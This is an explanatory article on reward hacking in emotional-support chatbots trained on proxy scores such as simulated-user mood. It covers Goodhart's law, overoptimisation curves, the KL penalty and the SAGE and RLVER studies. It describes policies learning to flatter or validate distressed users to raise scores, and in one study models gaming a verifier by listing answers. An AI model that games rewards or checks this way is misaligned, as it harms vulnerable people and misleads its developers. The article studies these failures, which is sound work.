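# Reward hacking in emotional-support AI: optimising for simulated users and emotion scores instead of human wellbeing

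## What is rewarded and what is wanted

Reward hacking in emotional-support AI means that a chatbot learns replies that earn high scores in training but do not help the people who receive them. These chatbots include companion apps and general-purpose assistants. *Emotional Support with Conversational AI* (Huang, Stodolska and Sultana, 2026) studied Reddit discussions in which people describe taking loneliness, relationship problems and questions about the meaning of their lives to such systems. Developers increasingly train them by reinforcement learning, in which the model receives a score for each reply and shifts towards the kinds of replies that score higher. Ideally the score would reflect whether people end up better off, but nobody can measure that fast enough to train on it. The score therefore comes from a substitute, such as a second language model playing a distressed user, a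 classifier that detects signs of empathy, a model that grades replies, or a real user's thumbs-up. Any of these scores can rise while the person's situation stays the same or gets worse.

In an invented example, a woman writes to a chatbot at eleven at night. Her manager harshly criticised her work in front of the team, she has barely slept for two days, and she plans to send a resignation letter before bed. The chatbot could tell her that her anger makes complete sense, that she has put up with more than most people would, and that she is brave and should trust her instincts. It could instead say that being criticised in public sounds humiliating, but that it is a bad idea to give up a salary after two nights without sleep, and ask whether any of the criticism was fair.

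An automatic scorer may well put the praising reply ahead. A classifier for emotional validation finds it in every clause of that reply and in only one sentence of the other. A language model that plays the woman, with instructions that she wants someone on her side, will probably report a drop in mood at the question about fairness, because that is a plausible reaction for such a person. And neither score covers the following morning, when she either has a job or doesn't. (The questioning reply could still be the worse one. The job may be ruining her health, and a clumsy question at the wrong moment can end a conversation. But the facts that would settle it are not in the transcript.)

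### How a chatbot learns from a score

Researchers call the model in training the policy because it amounts to a rule for choosing the next reply given the conversation so far. The rule is probabilistic. In response to the woman's message, the policy might produce something like the praising reply three times in ten and something like the questioning reply once in ten.

Training repeats a cycle of three steps. The model being trained first generates a batch of practice conversations, each called a rollout. A scorer then assigns each rollout a number, the reward. Finally, an algorithm updates the model by slightly adjusting its internal weights, so that replies from well-rewarded rollouts become more probable and replies from poorly rewarded ones less so. In *RLVER* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2025), for example, each rollout lasts at most ten turns, and the reward is the simulated user's final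 mood on a 100-point scale, divided by 100.

*Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced PPO, an update method that alternates between collecting rollouts and taking several optimisation steps on them. PPO removes the incentive to change the probability of a reply very far in any one round. It compares each reward with the prediction of a second network, the value model, to determine whether the reward was high or low for the situation. In language-model training, the value model is typically about as large as the policy.

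*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which does not use that second network. The policy produces several replies to the same prompt, and the algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from each reply's reward, then divides the result by the spread of rewards in the group. Training then makes replies that scored above the average more probable and those that scored below it less probable.

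Dividing by the spread matters when the scores are soft ones like mood. Suppose a group contains only the two replies from the example, and the scorer gives 0.82 to praise and 0.78 to the question. Each score is 0.02 from the average and the spread is also 0.02, so the replies enter the update at +1 and −1. Scores of 0.95 and 0.15 would have produced the same values. Real groups are larger (*DeepSeekMath* used 64 answers per question), and other differences between the replies then widen the spread. Still, a small but consistent bias in the scorer has a large effect on the update whenever the replies are otherwise about equally good.

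Developers usually add a KL penalty, which grows as the policy's distribution of replies moves away from the starting model's. This limits how far training can change the model, for better or worse. The rest of the update relies only on the score, which contains no information about why one reply scored higher than another.

### From the reply to the person's life

Developers want emotional-support AI to improve a person's wellbeing some weeks after a reply, but they mostly train the policy on a score that a machine gives the reply. That score stands in for the mood a real person would report on reading the reply, which in turn stands in for their later wellbeing.

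The score can be wrong even about the reply itself. If a classifier has learned to associate "that sounds really hard" with empathy, a policy can raise its score by using the phrase everywhere, including in a reply to someone who has just announced a promotion. Length, praise and simply repeating the user's feelings can raise the score in the same way.

A score can also describe the reply correctly but mispredict how the reader will react. A language model playing the woman produces a reaction that fits her persona, but it has no manager and has not heard the same reassurance on the two previous nights, as she may have. If the simulated user's mood improves in response to words the real woman would find hollow, the policy learns to write replies that are unlikely to help her.

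Even when a real person reports her mood honestly, her mood tonight doesn't show how her life will be next month. The woman may go to bed relieved and regret the letter for a year. Or the reassurance may work for an evening and need repeating every evening after that. Huang and colleagues describe similar tensions in the Reddit discussions, between support and dependency and between validation and delusion. They also count validation and reflective prompting among the ways these conversations support people, so the problem can't simply be that a chatbot validates. They caution that people who post on Reddit may not represent other users. A remark that lowers someone's mood for ten minutes can also be the most useful part of the conversation, and training on a mood score will discourage it.

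The usual sources of reward measure different points in this chain. An empathy identifier, a classifier that detects whether a reply shows a given kind of empathy, is closest to the text and does not estimate anyone's mood. An LLM judge, a general language model instructed to grade replies, also works from the text, though it may be told to consider the user's feelings. A reward model learns from preference data, often people's choices between pairs of replies. It therefore reflects human reactions to some degree, but often those of raters reading about someone else's trouble.

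A simulated user returns a number that is presented as the mood itself. A machine still produces that number, so researchers need to check whether it matches a real person's mood, as they would with any other score.

Approval from real users, such as a thumbs-up, a high rating or a longer chat, avoids the problem of simulation, but it doesn't show how someone is doing weeks later any more than the machine's score does. People can click thumbs-up because a reply was funny or agreed with them, or out of politeness. A long chat may mean that someone feels understood, or that she cannot sleep and has nobody else to talk to.

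### What wellbeing means and how researchers measure it

Wellbeing is how a person's life goes for them over time. The OECD's *Guidelines on Measuring Subjective Well-being* (2025) divide the subjective part of wellbeing into three components. Life evaluation is a person's considered judgement of their life or some aspect of it, such as how satisfied they are with their life overall. Affect is what they feel at a particular time. Eudaimonia is their sense that what they do is worthwhile, that they are competent, and that they are free to direct their own life. The guidelines recommend measuring all three and treat subjective wellbeing as one part of wellbeing, which also includes health, income, safety and social connections.

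For people in distress, functioning and symptoms also matter. Functioning is the ability to work, run a household and get on with others. Symptoms include poor sleep, loss of appetite and hopelessness. Momentary feeling, life satisfaction, functioning and symptoms tend to move together, but one can improve while another gets worse. After sending her letter, the woman might feel elated for a day, sleep better for a week, and have trouble paying the rent by the end of the month.

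Momentary feeling is the only one of these components that resembles what an emotion score is meant to measure, and it is also the shortest-lived. The OECD notes that the most accurate questions about affect ask people to look back over a short period, such as 24 hours. Such an answer is weak evidence of how the person's month has gone.

Some short questionnaires measure wellbeing over a longer period. In the WHO-5, which the WHO (2024) republished as an open-access tool, people rate five items from 0 (at no time) to 5 (all of the time). The items cover how often in the last two weeks they have felt cheerful, felt calm, felt active, woken up rested, and had a daily life full of interesting things. Multiplying the total by four gives a score between 0 and 100. A score below 50 suggests poor mental wellbeing and is a reason to investigate further, for instance for depression.

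The PHQ-9 covers depression directly. Its nine questions match the nine diagnostic criteria in force at the time, including low mood, loss of interest, disturbed sleep and thoughts of self-harm. They also refer to the last two weeks. Each answer is scored from 0 (not at all) to 3 (nearly every day), for a maximum of 27. In a further, unscored question, people rate how difficult these problems have made it to work, look after things at home or get along with others.

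Kroenke, Spitzer and Williams (2001), in *The PHQ-9*, gave a depression questionnaire to 6,000 patients in American clinics, and mental health professionals interviewed 580 of them without knowing their scores. A score of 10 or more correctly identified 88% of those with major depression and wrongly flagged 12% of those without it. Because only 7% of the interviewed patients had major depression, most of those flagged did not have it. The PHQ-9 is therefore itself a proxy, though researchers have checked it against a better measure, the professionals' interviews.

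The same data show that the components are only loosely related. Patients with higher PHQ-9 scores functioned worse, but the correlation was 0.52 in size for social functioning and 0.43 for the ability to carry out everyday roles such as work, where 1 would be a perfect correlation. The WHO-5 and the PHQ-9 also overlap only partly. *Supportive Text Messaging and Peer Support for Patients in the 6 Months*, a trial with people who had just left psychiatric hospital, cites a correlation of −0.73 between them, so either one accounts for roughly half of the variation in the other.

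Such a questionnaire would be hard to use as the reward because a rollout takes minutes and both questionnaires look back two weeks. By the time the woman fills in a WHO-5, her answers also reflect whether the manager apologised and whether her sister came to visit, so it would take a great many people to pick out the effect of one style of reply. The questionnaire would also be hard to use with GRPO. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a book on training methods, explains that GRPO often uses many more samples per prompt than PPO because a reply's value depends entirely on how it compares with the others in its group. A simulated user can react to 64 different answers to the same message about a bad night, but a real person lives through that night only once. Although these obstacles complicate training, researchers can still give people the questionnaires before and after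 they use a finished system, as trials do.

### Telling reward hacking from other failures

A proxy score is a measurable stand-in for the thing wanted. Reward hacking is raising the proxy score in ways that do not serve, or that harm, what the score was meant to measure. It requires no cunning from the model. If praise happens to score well, training updates make praise more common, whether or not anything in the model represents the difference between praise and help. A chart of reward during training shows whether the score rose, but not whether the intended benefit followed. To check for the benefit, developers need a held-out evaluator, which is a judge, a simulator or a group of people that had no part in producing the reward.

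Ordinary lack of skill can look like reward hacking. A weak model writes "I'm here for you" because it can do no better, while a heavily trained one may write it because the phrase was rewarded thousands of times. Distinguishing them requires their training histories, since a single transcript is not enough. The weak model has a low score, and training it on a sound reward should improve both its score and the help it gives. In the heavily trained model, the phrase became more common as the score rose.

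Random error in the scorer, such as giving the same reply 0.6 on one occasion and 0.8 on the next, mostly cancels over many rollouts, though it slows training. A standing bonus for praise never cancels, because every rollout with praise in it gets the bonus. If the scorer always overrates one odd phrase, someone who checks a few dozen replies by hand would take the error for noise, but training can still find the phrase and reinforce it for as long as it raises the score.

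The hardest case to classify is a scorer that accurately measures the wrong thing. For example, a developer who wants to improve people's lives might train a policy on a perfect measure of mood. The developer's goal and the measure differ before training starts, but this may do no harm for a long time, because a policy that learns to pay attention to what people tell it could improve both mood and wellbeing. Hacking begins when training finds replies that improve mood without improving wellbeing, such as telling the woman to press send. A more precise measure of mood would not fix this, whereas a better classifier would help against a policy that exploits stock phrases. Whether this counts as reward hacking also depends on what the developer claims the score shows. A developer who promises only a better mood can fairly say that nothing was hacked, but not if they present the score as evidence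 that people are better off.

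## Why more optimisation can raise the score and lower the benefit

A mathematical definition of reward hacking leaves the developer's claims aside and compares two rewards directly: the proxy used in training and the true reward it stands in for. Write J for the average reward that a policy earns. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call a pair of rewards hackable if some change of policy, from π to π′, raises J for one reward and lowers it for the other:

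J_proxy(π′) > J_proxy(π) while J_true(π′) < J_true(π)

Suppose π usually asks the woman with the resignation letter whether any of the criticism was fair, and π′ usually praises her courage. If π′ earns the higher mood score but people like her fare better with π, the mood score and the benefit are a hackable pair.

For almost every pair of proxy and true rewards, some change of policy raises the proxy and lowers the true reward. Skalse and colleagues prove that, when all probabilistic policies are allowed, the only exceptions are pairs that rank all policies in the same order and pairs in which one reward gives every policy the same value. To see why, suppose both rewards run from 0 to 1, with one policy the best on both and another the worst on both. (If no such policies exist, the rewards already rank some policies in opposite orders.) A third policy scores 0.7 on the proxy and 0.4 on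 the true reward. A fourth tosses a weighted coin before each conversation, following the best policy 55% of the time and the worst one otherwise, so it scores 0.55 on both. Replacing the fourth policy with the third raises the proxy by 0.15 and lowers the true reward by 0.15. Such a swap is always available unless each policy's proxy score equals its true score.

By this test, any practical emotion score is hackable with respect to wellbeing, so the test can't separate dangerous scores from harmless ones. Skalse and colleagues call their definition "arguably too strict" and hackability "far from a guarantee of hacking", since training may never lead to the harmful change. They show that the result no longer holds when only a finite set of policies is available. For example, an owner who values three clean rooms equally can safely reward a robot for cleaning only two of them, provided the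 robot either cleans a room or leaves it alone. Rewarding a single room is unsafe, because cleaning only that room then scores higher than cleaning the other two.

*Correlated Proxies* (2024) sets a more practical test. A proxy counts as hackable if it correlates with the true reward across a base policy's behaviour, but the policy that maximises it earns less true reward than the base policy. For a support chatbot, this would mean that people are worse off with the trained model than with the model it started from.

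### Goodhart's law in conversation

The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to collapse when someone uses them for control. The usual modern wording of Goodhart's law is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms by which this happens, which often occur together.

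The mildest form of this problem is regressional Goodhart: selecting the highest-scoring reply favours replies whose scores are too high by chance. If a noisy empathy identifier ranks twenty equally kind replies, the top one will be a reply whose wording happens to raise its score, and that score will overstate how good the reply is. This happens with any inexact measure, though if the errors are only random noise, the top-scoring reply is still the best guess.

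Extremal Goodhart is more dangerous because optimisation moves into a region where nobody has checked the relationship between score and benefit. In ordinary conversations, replies that name the person's feelings may well be better than replies that ignore them. A scorer trained on such conversations may then give its top score to a reply that names feelings in every sentence and offers nothing else, although its training data contained no such replies. *Embedded Agency* (2019) likens the difference between regressional and extremal Goodhart to that between interpolation and extrapolation. It adds that the extremal kind is harder to anticipate because behaviour changes sharply as optimisation increases.

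In causal Goodhart, an intervention produces the sign of a good outcome without producing the outcome. For example, people who feel better after a conversation often say so. If a policy ends every reply with "does that feel a little lighter?", more users will politely agree, and their agreement will become a less reliable sign of relief.

Adversarial Goodhart requires another party with its own aims. If a health service buys whichever chatbot has the best published emotion score, vendors have a reason to tune their chatbots to that score.

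### Choosing the best of sixteen replies

A small calculation shows how the same selection method can help or harm. Suppose replies vary in helpfulness, H, and flattery, E, which are independent and normally distributed with mean zero. Helpfulness has a standard deviation of 1. The scorer rewards flattery equally with helpfulness, so the score is S = H + E. But each unit of flattery does half a unit of harm, so the benefit is W = H − 0.5E. The policy writes 16 replies and the app sends the one with the highest score (best-of-n).

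Let flattery also have a standard deviation of 1. Variances of independent quantities add, so the score has a variance of 2 and a standard deviation of 1.414. The largest of 16 draws from a standard normal distribution averages 1.766, so the chosen reply's score averages 1.766 × 1.414 = 2.50.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) prove in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* that when a score is the sum of independent, normally distributed quantities, each one's expected share of the score is proportional to its variance. Helpfulness and flattery have equal variances here, so each contributes 1.25. The benefit therefore rises by 1.25 − 0.5 × 1.25, or about 0.62. The score rises four times as much as the benefit, but people do gain.

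If helpfulness and flattery have standard deviations of 1 and 3, the score's variance is 1 + 9 = 10, and only a tenth of the selected score comes from helpfulness.

| Standard deviation of flattery | Rise in score | Part due to helpfulness | Part due to flattery | Change in benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.50 | 1.25 | 1.25 | +0.62 |
| 3 | 5.58 | 0.56 | 5.03 | −1.95 |

The score rises more than twice as much with the second scorer as with the first, but the people receiving the replies are worse off. Choosing from more candidates increases the benefit when the variance of flattery is below 2 and reduces it when the variance is above 2. With 1,000 replies to choose from, the expected maximum is 3.24, and the change in benefit becomes +1.15 with the first scorer and −3.59 with the second.

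In this model, the benefit never rises and then falls as optimisation increases. A developer could also detect the bad scorer before using it by collecting independent ratings of a few hundred ordinary replies. Across such replies, the correlation between score and benefit is 0.32 in the first case and −0.61 in the second.

Real training is harder to analyse, partly because it breaks the calculation's assumptions. Helpfulness and flattery may not be independent, since a warm reply can be both helpful and flattering. The harm may not be proportional to the flattery either, because a little praise may do someone good even if a lot would mislead her. The calculation also covers only one reply to one reader, so it omits the effect of hearing the same praise every night. Most importantly, best-of-n chooses among replies that the starting model already writes, whereas reinforcement learning changes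 which replies the model writes. If the spread of flattery widens from 1 to 3 during training, the benefit can rise for a while and then fall.

### The KL penalty

The KL penalty, which limits this drift, is based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence. For a starting policy π₀ and a trained policy π, the divergence is a sum over all possible replies y:

KL(π‖π₀) = Σ π(y) log [π(y) / π₀(y)]

The KL divergence is zero when the trained and starting models are identical, and it grows as the trained model favours replies that the starting model rarely gave. If the starting model praises the woman in 30% of its replies and the trained model does so in 90%, and nothing else changes, the divergence is 0.9 × log(0.9/0.3) + 0.1 × log(0.1/0.7), or about 0.79 nats (the unit for natural logarithms).

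As Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, write the usual objective, training looks for the policy that maximises

average reward − β × KL(π‖π₀)

where β sets the strength of the penalty. The best policy under this objective multiplies each reply's starting probability by exp(reward/β) and rescales the results to add up to one. Suppose β is 0.1, and the scorer gives 0.82 to praise and 0.78 to everything else. The share of praising replies then goes from 30% to only 39%. With scores of 0.95 and 0.15 it goes above 99.9%. The penalty thus holds back weak preferences of the scorer and lets strong ones through, and it does so whether or not they are correct. (GRPO weakens the protection against small biases in implementations that add the penalty after dividing by the group's spread.)

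For the calculation above, the formula gives a change in benefit of (1 − 0.5 × the variance of flattery)/β. With a standard deviation of 3, the change is −1.75 at β = 2 and −0.88 at β = 4. A stronger penalty shrinks harms and gains in the same proportion, but it can't turn one into the other.

### What the overoptimisation curves showed

In 2022 Gao and colleagues measured how benefit changes as optimisation continues. Because human labels are expensive, they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, the gold model, in place of human labellers. It labelled 100,000 pairs of replies. They used 90% of these labels to train proxy reward models of between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, and kept the rest for validation. They then optimised a policy against each proxy, using best-of-n or PPO, and scored the results with the gold model.

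The gold score rose at first and later fell while the proxy score went on rising. The researchers fitted the gold score, R, with two formulas in which d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy:

Best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

In these formulas, β is a fitted number, unrelated to the penalty strength above. Broadly, α sets how steeply the gold score climbs at the start, and β sets how strongly the curve bends down. For best-of-n, the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β) and falls back to its starting value at twice that distance, which is four times the KL divergence. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula from experiments with up to 1,000 candidates, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000.

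The square root has a theoretical basis. If rewards are normally distributed, a policy with a divergence of K nats can raise its average reward by at most √(2K) standard deviations. Choosing the best of 16 gives a divergence of log 16 − 15/16 = 1.84 nats. The maximum gain at that divergence is 1.92 standard deviations, and the actual gain is 1.766.

Larger reward models had a smaller β, so optimisation against them could go further before the gold score fell. More training data also helped, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. A larger policy gained less from optimisation, but its gold score peaked at almost the same divergence as a smaller policy's. Gao and colleagues attributed the downturn mainly to extremal Goodhart, because regressional Goodhart with normal noise would only have slowed the rise. They did not expect adversarial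 effects from models of that strength and advised caution in extrapolating to stronger ones.

In these experiments, the KL penalty raised the proxy score for any given divergence but did not measurably raise the gold score, so its effect resembled stopping training early. The researchers warned that this result might depend on their training settings.

The curves show the gap between a proxy and the gold model. Gao and colleagues note that they leave out any gap between the labels and what people actually intend, and this further limit matters more for emotional support. If the gold model measured a simulated user's mood, the curves would show how training affected that mood, but wellbeing could have started to fall well before the mood score peaked.

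### What later work confirmed and revised

Later studies have found the same shape in other methods. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) examined training on preference data without a separate reward model, and used GPT-4's verdicts in place of a gold model. The reinforcement-learning formula fitted there too, with half the error of a quadratic curve. A correction for reply length did not remove the overoptimisation and may have made it worse. (Length exploitation also appeared in the training of Echo-N1, an empathetic dialogue model.)

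Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for how the curves depend on the amount of preference data. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) proposes one, in which the achievable gain grows roughly as √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons and K is the maximum divergence. Once K exceeds about log M, the data cannot support further gains, and more optimisation risks exploiting the proxy's errors. Adding data raises the achievable gain very slowly. While log M is the limit, going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles log M and raises the gain by about 41%.

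Aouad and colleagues tested the rule with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, and up to 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest proxy, √log M accounted for 99.2% of the variation in peak gold reward, while a straight line in M accounted for 57.1%. Plain log M accounted for 99.0%, so the experiment is stronger evidence for slow growth than for the exact formula. They selected and reweighted stored replies without training a policy, and a machine again supplied the preferences. More comparisons from a biased judge would also only make the proxy reproduce that bias more exactly.

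The KL penalty deserves somewhat more credit. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) compared it with an objective that rewards varied output without reference to the starting model. In a model with 2.8 billion parameters, training with this objective rapidly overoptimised at learning rates above one ten-millionth, while KL-constrained training stayed stable at one millionth. But no particular level of divergence from the starting model was safe or unsafe in general. Levels that accompanied severe overoptimisation in this model caused no immediate collapse in models with 1 billion and 6.9 billion parameters.

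### Rare, enormous errors

The KL penalty is weak when a scorer sometimes makes enormous errors. Errors are heavy-tailed if the chance of one larger than x shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of x. Suppose the chance that a scorer overrates a reply by more than x points is 1/x³ for large x. It then overrates one reply in a billion by more than 1,000 points. A policy that writes such replies five times in a thousand, and otherwise behaves as before, raises its average score by at least 5 points, with a KL divergence from the original policy of only about 0.07 nats. With errors above a million points, five such replies in a million also add at least 5 points, and the divergence is about 0.00014 nats.

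If errors in the score are normally distributed, the original model writes extremely overrated replies so rarely that making them common enough to affect the average score requires a large KL divergence from that model. If the errors have a standard deviation of 1, raising the share of replies overrated by more than 10 points to five in a thousand requires a divergence of about 0.23 nats and adds only about 0.05 to the average score.

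Kwa and colleagues prove that when the starting model's rewards are heavy-tailed, a policy can reach an arbitrarily high average reward while its KL divergence from that model stays arbitrarily small. If the benefit is light-tailed, such a policy helps people no more than the starting model did, because nearly all its replies are the same as before. They call this catastrophic Goodhart. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) finds a worse outcome when the errors follow a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's. Among the top-scoring options, a higher score then goes with a lower value of the goal.

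Existing reward models may not be prone to catastrophic Goodhart. Kwa and colleagues examined two open ones and found that the scores looked mostly light-tailed, although they could not search every possible text. In one test they searched for text with an extreme score. Using the best result 1% of the time would have required more than 13 nats of KL divergence for a gain of about 0.02. A bounded score, such as the mood reward in RLVER, also rules out catastrophic Goodhart, but a policy can still reach the top of the scale by flattery.

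Kwa and colleagues prove that if the error is light-tailed and independent of the benefit, and the benefit has no upper limit, weakening the penalty raises the benefit without limit. This guarantee doesn't apply to the calculation with 16 replies, even though every quantity is normally distributed, because the error and the benefit aren't independent. The error is S − W = 1.5E, and since flattery also lowers W, the largest errors tend to fall on the more harmful replies.

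More optimisation can lower the benefit even when the scorer's errors average zero. A scorer might be exact for very good and very bad replies but erratic for mediocre ones, overrating them as often as it underrates them. If those errors are large enough, an extremely high score is more likely to belong to an overrated mediocre reply than to an excellent one, and strong selection brings the benefit back down to the average. Kwa and colleagues suspect that some dependence between error and benefit explains why the 2022 gold scores fell even though reward models appear light-tailed.

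### When a proxy is safe enough to optimise

These results don't show that harm is inevitable. In the calculation, people benefited when flattery varied little, and the gold scores rose before they fell. An imperfect proxy can be "safe enough" if that means people end up better off than with the starting model.

The score should correlate with benefit among the replies the policy writes. Checking this on the starting model's replies can expose a scorer that is already wrong, but training changes the replies, so developers have to repeat the check. Measuring a judge's accuracy on a fixed set of examples can't replace these checks. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) cites several earlier evaluations that distinguish such accuracy from the trained policy's performance.

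Developers also have to stop training before it starts to lower the benefit to users. A KL limit and a large preference dataset both help, but neither identifies the point where that benefit peaks. To find it, developers need a held-out evaluator whose errors differ from the scorer's, and they need to stop when its ratings level off, even if the reward is still rising. Some rubric-based training uses several judges for this kind of check.

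Developers can also repair the proxy during training. Under simplifying assumptions, Gao and colleagues calculate that retraining the reward model k times on fresh feedback raises the final gold score by an amount proportional to log k, so each doubling of k brings the same gain. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) also reports that retraining slows overoptimisation but brings diminishing returns. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proves, under its own assumptions, that a proxy corrected in this way is not hackable under the definition in *Correlated Proxies*.

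A stricter check can sometimes remove a shortcut. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (2026) studied models that had to infer a logical rule from examples. Models trained by reinforcement learning often listed the answer for each example instead, and a simple checker accepted the list. In controlled training, the shortcut disappeared when the checker also required the answer to hold in logically equivalent versions of the task. The researchers could build that checker because they knew what a correct rule had to do. Nobody can specify what a correct reply to the woman at eleven at night has to do, so developers have to find out from people how they fared.

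## Training on the emotions of simulated users

Learning from people how they fared takes weeks, so several research groups train on the mood that a simulated user reports after each reply. In *Sentient Agent as a Judge*, Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2025) introduced SAGE, a simulated user built at the Chinese technology company Tencent. They built it to test existing chatbots and described training on its feedback as a later step. Wang and colleagues, a team that included some of the same researchers, took that step with RLVER, which they presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR 2026. Its reward is the simulated user's final mood divided by 100.

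### How the simulated user arrives at a mood

Each simulated user combines a language model with a persona, a background, a goal and a hidden intention. To create the persona, the researchers give a language model three character traits, three sentences the person might say to friends, and an age. The model adds a name, an occupation, habits, hobbies and a way of speaking. The background is a story with a timeline, a conflict and failed attempts at a solution. The goal in emotional-support scenarios is to have a heart-to-heart talk. The hidden intention is what the person wants from that talk but will not say outright, such as agreement that they were not at fault.

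Before the conversation starts, the language model also writes down which kinds of reply will raise this character's emotion score and which will lower it. After each reply from the chatbot, the model answers a fixed list of questions: what the reply is meant to express, whether it fits the character's goal and hidden intention, what the character is thinking, and how the character feels about the reply. The model then changes the emotion score, which runs from 0 to 100, by between −10 and +10 points.

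A second prompt then uses the new score and the character's thoughts to generate the character's next message. The character may hint at its needs but must not reveal its hidden intention. It says thank you and goodbye when the score reaches 100, and breaks off the conversation if the score is very low.

Suppose SAGE simulated the woman with the resignation letter, and her hidden intention was to hear that she was not at fault. The reply that praises her courage might add 8 points, and the one that asks whether any of the criticism was fair might subtract 5. If her hidden intention were to reflect on her own part in the episode, the scores might be reversed. The score depends on her scripted intention and doesn't account for whether her manager's criticism was fair or whether she can pay the rent.

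The prompt also defines the emotion score as combining the character's mood and its participation, meaning whether it enjoys and is engaged in the conversation. A high score therefore partly means that the chat was pleasant, which is closer to a user's approval than to the OECD's recommended questions about affect.

### The evidence behind the score

Zhang and colleagues compared the emotion score with the Barrett-Lennard Relationship Inventory, a questionnaire about whether a helper comes across as understanding, respectful and sincere. Across the chatbots they tested, the correlation was 0.818. But the same language model, DeepSeek-V3, produced both the emotion score and the inventory ratings. It played the simulated users, wrote their inner thoughts, and then rated those thoughts against 12 statements from the inventory. In a second comparison, DeepSeek-V3 rated the conversations for natural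 flow, attentiveness and depth of connection, and the correlation with the emotion score was 0.788. These results mostly show that the model's emotion score agrees with its other ratings of the same conversations.

In a further check, four human annotators read 100 dialogue contexts, with the same information as the simulated user, and judged whether its emotion should go up or down. SAGE agreed with individual annotators 85.3% of the time, more often than they agreed with each other (78.5%), so it seems to judge the direction of the change about as well as an outside reader. However, the annotators did not estimate the size of the change, which the reward depends on. If praise adds 8 points and a question adds 3, an annotator would confirm that both should improve the mood, but a policy would still learn to praise.

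Replacing DeepSeek-V3 with GPT-4o or one of two Gemini models as SAGE's simulated user changed the ranking of ten chatbots only a little, with rank correlations between 0.84 and 0.94. DeepSeek-V3 also did not rate its own replies especially highly, placing its December 2024 version twelfth of 18 chatbots with a score of 37.6. These results are decent evidence that SAGE works as a test of ordinary chatbots, but weaker evidence that it works as a reward. A policy trained on DeepSeek-V3's reactions may find replies that please that model in particular, and the ten chatbots had no such training.

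### What "verifiable" means

RLVER stands for reinforcement learning with verifiable emotion rewards. The name comes from that of an established method for mathematics and programming, in which a program compares an answer with the known solution or runs the code against tests. Wang and colleagues use "verifiable" in a weaker sense, to mean that each emotion score follows from set reasoning steps, based on the persona, the conversation so far and the character's goals, and that a person can read those steps afterwards. They call the scores deterministic and contrast them with those of learned reward models, which are hard to interpret.

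Written reasons help developers see what training will reinforce, for example when +9 appears next to a note that the chatbot finally took the user's side. But because the user is invented, there is no correct mood to check the score against. The reasons also come from the same model as the score, so they can share its mistakes.

A score can also be reproducible and still wrong. Making it deterministic removes random noise but not any bias towards praise, which does more harm in training. To find such a bias, researchers have to compare simulated users with people who seek support.

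### How far the scores rose

Wang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model with 7 billion parameters and no special preparation for emotional support. They wrote 500 training scenarios and 100 test scenarios around the same eight hidden intentions. Conversations lasted at most ten turns (an appendix gives eight), and DeepSeek-V3 played the user in both training and testing. The researchers told Qwen that it was chatting with a friend and should improve the friend's mood or bring the two of them closer. In half of the runs, Qwen also had to write its thoughts before each reply, and it received no reward if it left them out.

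The main test, the Sentient Benchmark, used the emotional-support scenarios. In a second test, called chit-chat, SAGE characters made everyday conversation. A conversation counted as a failure if its final score was below 10.

| Model | Sentient Benchmark | Failed conversations | Chit-chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, untrained | 13.3 | 76% | 37.8 |
| PPO, without thinking | 61.7 | 23% | 53.4 |
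| PPO, with thinking | 79.2 | 9% | 62.1 |
| GRPO, without thinking | 68.3 | 10% | 49.2 |
| GRPO, with thinking | 72.0 | 10% | 53.0 |
| GPT-4o (March 2025) | 79.9 | 4% | 80.9 |

The failure column refers to the Sentient Benchmark. The best trained model scored only slightly lower on tests of other abilities, going from 77.8 to 76.6 in mathematics and from 70.4 to 68.6 in following instructions. Wang and colleagues describe their GRPO updates as "KL-free", so those runs apparently had no KL penalty.

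The best trained model scored within a point of GPT-4o on the benchmark that resembled its training, but almost 19 points below it in chit-chat. Ordinary specialisation could explain this, since comforting people and making small talk are different skills. The model could also have adapted to the habits of the characters in the training scenarios. Chit-chat scores still rose by up to 24 points, so some of what the model learned carried over to other scenarios, at least with characters from the same simulator.

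### Empathy or a taste for praise

Wang and colleagues argue that their model did not hack the reward, partly because it did not raise its score by writing more, a common shortcut. With PPO, the model that wrote out its thoughts at first produced shorter text than the non-thinking model, and its text grew longer only after its emotion score had passed the other model's. With GRPO, the thinking model produced less text than the non-thinking one for most of the training. This is reasonable evidence that length did not drive the gains, but it does not rule out praise or agreement, since both take few words.

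They also argue that no single style of reply should please every simulated user, because the users have eight different hidden intentions among them. To see what the policy had learned, they had DeepSeek-V3 label the support strategies in its replies. Praise and "deep empathy" became much more common. In the PPO run with thinking, deep empathy rose from 0.8 to 6.53 on their measure of frequency, while advice stayed below 1.1 in every run. They regard advice and problem analysis as the low-effort shortcuts here and say the reward kept the policy away from them. In the same PPO run, the average effect of advice on the emotion score also rose from about −4 to above zero, and they conclude that the policy learned when advice is welcome.

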